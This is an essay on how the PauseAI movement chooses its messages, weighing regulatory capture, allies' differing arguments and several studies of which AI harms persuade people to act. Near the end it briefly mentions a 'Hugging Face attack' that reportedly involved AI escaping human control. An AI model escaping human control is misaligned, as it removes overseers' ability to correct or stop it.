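A commenter passed on an objection, made in a private group chat, that when inexperienced activists stir up a lot of political feeling, more skilled political actors tend to take it over. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the American public from the railway companies but may have ended up helping them suppress competition. AI companies could similarly set up a sham safety body, win exemptions for their own research and use the rules against their rivals. PauseAI's supporters might go along with this without much objection.

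The commenter still supported campaigning for a halt and raised the objection as a danger to plan for. Da Rui, who wrote the appeal with Fournes, replied that PauseAI would keep its demand clear enough for people to notice tampering, and would teach members to expect tricks from the industry. But members can only notice a bad treaty if they know what a good one is meant to prevent, so this reply is a reason to explain extinction to recruits early, whatever brought them in.

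PauseAI Australia accepts almost any reason for joining, but its founding director said that the group keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists. When someone raises data centres, the group tries to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

A London marcher welcomed this and wished PauseAI would do the same in Britain. They supported the coalition but complained that one PauseAI representative had not mentioned existential risk in a speech, and that campaigns aimed at British MPs had left it out too. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did talk about existential risk at the march, so the complaint may apply to only one of their speeches.

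The same person disputed a claim in the appeal that would have been rare evidence of people changing their minds. PauseAI's leaders had written that people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly after the march. The marcher remembered no convergence and doubted that anyone had been persuaded. In the marcher's view, extinction was on the tables' lists of worries because some people already believed in the risk when they arrived.

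### A supporter who rejects his allies' arguments

A programmer who had quit his job to work on one of AI's dangers described a related dilemma on the Effective Altruism Forum. He feared that AI would help ordinary people create pandemics, make totalitarian surveillance easier to maintain, and gradually take control of critical systems without adequate safeguards. But by temperament he favored better technology and building things. He often agreed with the conclusion of people resisting AI but thought their reasons were poor.

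He rejected four common objections:

- **Energy and water.** He thought people massively overstated AI's consumption, and that societies could build more solar power and desalination plants.
- **Reliability.** Critics compare AI's typical judgement with the best human judgement, although people often fall well short of their best.
- **Art.** Earlier technology had led to a world with more artists than ever, and he expected people to spend even more time on art as it became easier to make.
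- **Automation of tasks.** He thought it was usually good to automate a task, because people could then do something else. Programmers had already automated much of what their predecessors did in 1970.

He found other complaints very reasonable. AI makes scams cheaper and cheating at school hard to resist when classmates are doing it. He also worried about long-run employment. Railways and lorries at first increased demand for horses, which still did some jobs better, but horses became economically marginal as the machines improved. He expected the same to happen to people, possibly quite soon.

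If AI policy were only a choice between faster and slower, he and the people he disagreed with would choose the same one, and he knew that successful movements usually have to accept members with very different values. But he thought that people who reflexively stressed the drawbacks of new things had done serious harm by blocking housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he didn't want to encourage that habit. He decided to keep objecting to arguments he thought were wrong, while trying harder to emphasise where he and his allies agreed.

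One reader advised him not to spend much effort on people who already roughly agreed about what to do, since others would be more useful to persuade. That is sensible advice for a private conversation, but it is less helpful to PauseAI, which has to choose what to print on its leaflets. An exaggerated claim about water might bring in climate campaigners, but PauseAI could lose the trust of people like this programmer, who closely resembles the techno-optimist in its FAQ.

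His lists suggest a partial solution. PauseAI can talk about jobs without offending him, because he also fears that better AI will leave people without work.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some AI ethics activists suspect that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. If they are right, PauseAI could hardly lead with extinction and expect those activists to march with it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the suspicion in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

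Some participants read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

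The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines. A plus sign means that people gave a higher rating.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | not comparable | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | not comparable | +0.12 |
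| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi planned to test 69 hypotheses, enough that a few results would look significant by chance. They adjusted for this, and only the figures in bold remained statistically significant. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and there was no consistent sign that they made people worry less about immediate harms.

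The −0.42 estimate is worrying because it suggests that people who read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms were less serious. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the adjustment, and it may well have been chance, since the estimate in the larger June experiment was slightly positive. In June, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

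These experiments are reassuring about ordinary readers, though five headlines are little exposure compared with years of campaigning. They also don't show how talk of extinction affects ministers, editors and funders, who have limited time and money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the findings weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open whether such talk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. An AI ethics activist who calls PauseAI a distraction might mean that it diverts these resources.

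### Which messages make people act?

A message can increase people's concern without persuading them to do anything. In a pilot experiment Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to report more concern, and doing so takes much less effort than going to a protest.

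*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) directly compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. On average, each person saw every message about three times.

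Jobs came first and children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall, and most groups ranked it worst or second worst, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest it ranked low because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

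The method forces people to choose between messages, so some theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive. It also measures which messages people prefer, not what they do afterwards. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most popular message might therefore recruit fewer campaigners than its score suggests.

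Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tried to measure action as well. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it proposed testing messages about different harms and recording whether people would sign a petition or join a campaign. In March 2026 the lab ran a trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the results.

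Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the results so that the top one was 100. If so, the 14 means that extinction did far worse than the environment, not that only 14% of people would act on it. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

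The post is a second-hand account by a newcomer to AI safety and isn't always reliable. For example, it cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, write that it has held steady at around 60%. Sceptics may note that Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion and that the Climate Emergency Fund is one of its funders. But the lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to arrange a convenient result.

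The post argues that events confirm the trial's findings. About 300 people came to the London march, while more than 1,800 signed a petition in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes a minute and the residents could win by persuading local officials. The post itself notes that data centre opponents are mostly protesting about bills, noise and water, not AI in the abstract.

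If the lab's result holds up, it is awkward for a movement that calls itself pro-technology, because the most effective message is about the environment, the subject on which the programmer thought critics exaggerated most. PauseAI might also recruit many people with that message and then disappoint them, since a pause would leave existing data centres running.

The danger that frightens people most may not be the one that moves them to act, either. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Limits on these weapons have some political support. In a February 2026 American poll reported in ITIF's *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026), 53% said AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while 29% said companies should be required to give the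 military full access. But a pause on frontier AI wouldn't stop many of these weapons.

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns about everyday harms could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. After a chatbot contributes to a suicide, for example, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could achieve nothing more than age limits for chatbots. Even if it succeeded, it would lead to regulation of AI development rather than the halt PauseAI wants.

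In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and grouped them by their attitudes. One group, which it called Tech-Positive Urbanites, represented about 20 million people. They use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, but they are also very worried about it, especially its effect on their jobs, and they protest much more often than average. The survey suggests that PauseAI could recruit these techno-optimists by talking about work.

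Campaigners can raise more than one danger in a speech. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages to American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with men and women on both sides. The story began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face attack, and ended with possible future catastrophes.

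PauseAI already recommends something close to this for interviews. The attack helps connect the parts because it has already happened and also involved AI escaping human control. The PauseAI campaigner who gave up on recruiting artists could probably accept such a speech, as long as it got to extinction before the audience left. But focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is, and these participants responded to the story by supporting safety guardrails. PauseAI would still have to persuade them that guardrails weren't enough.
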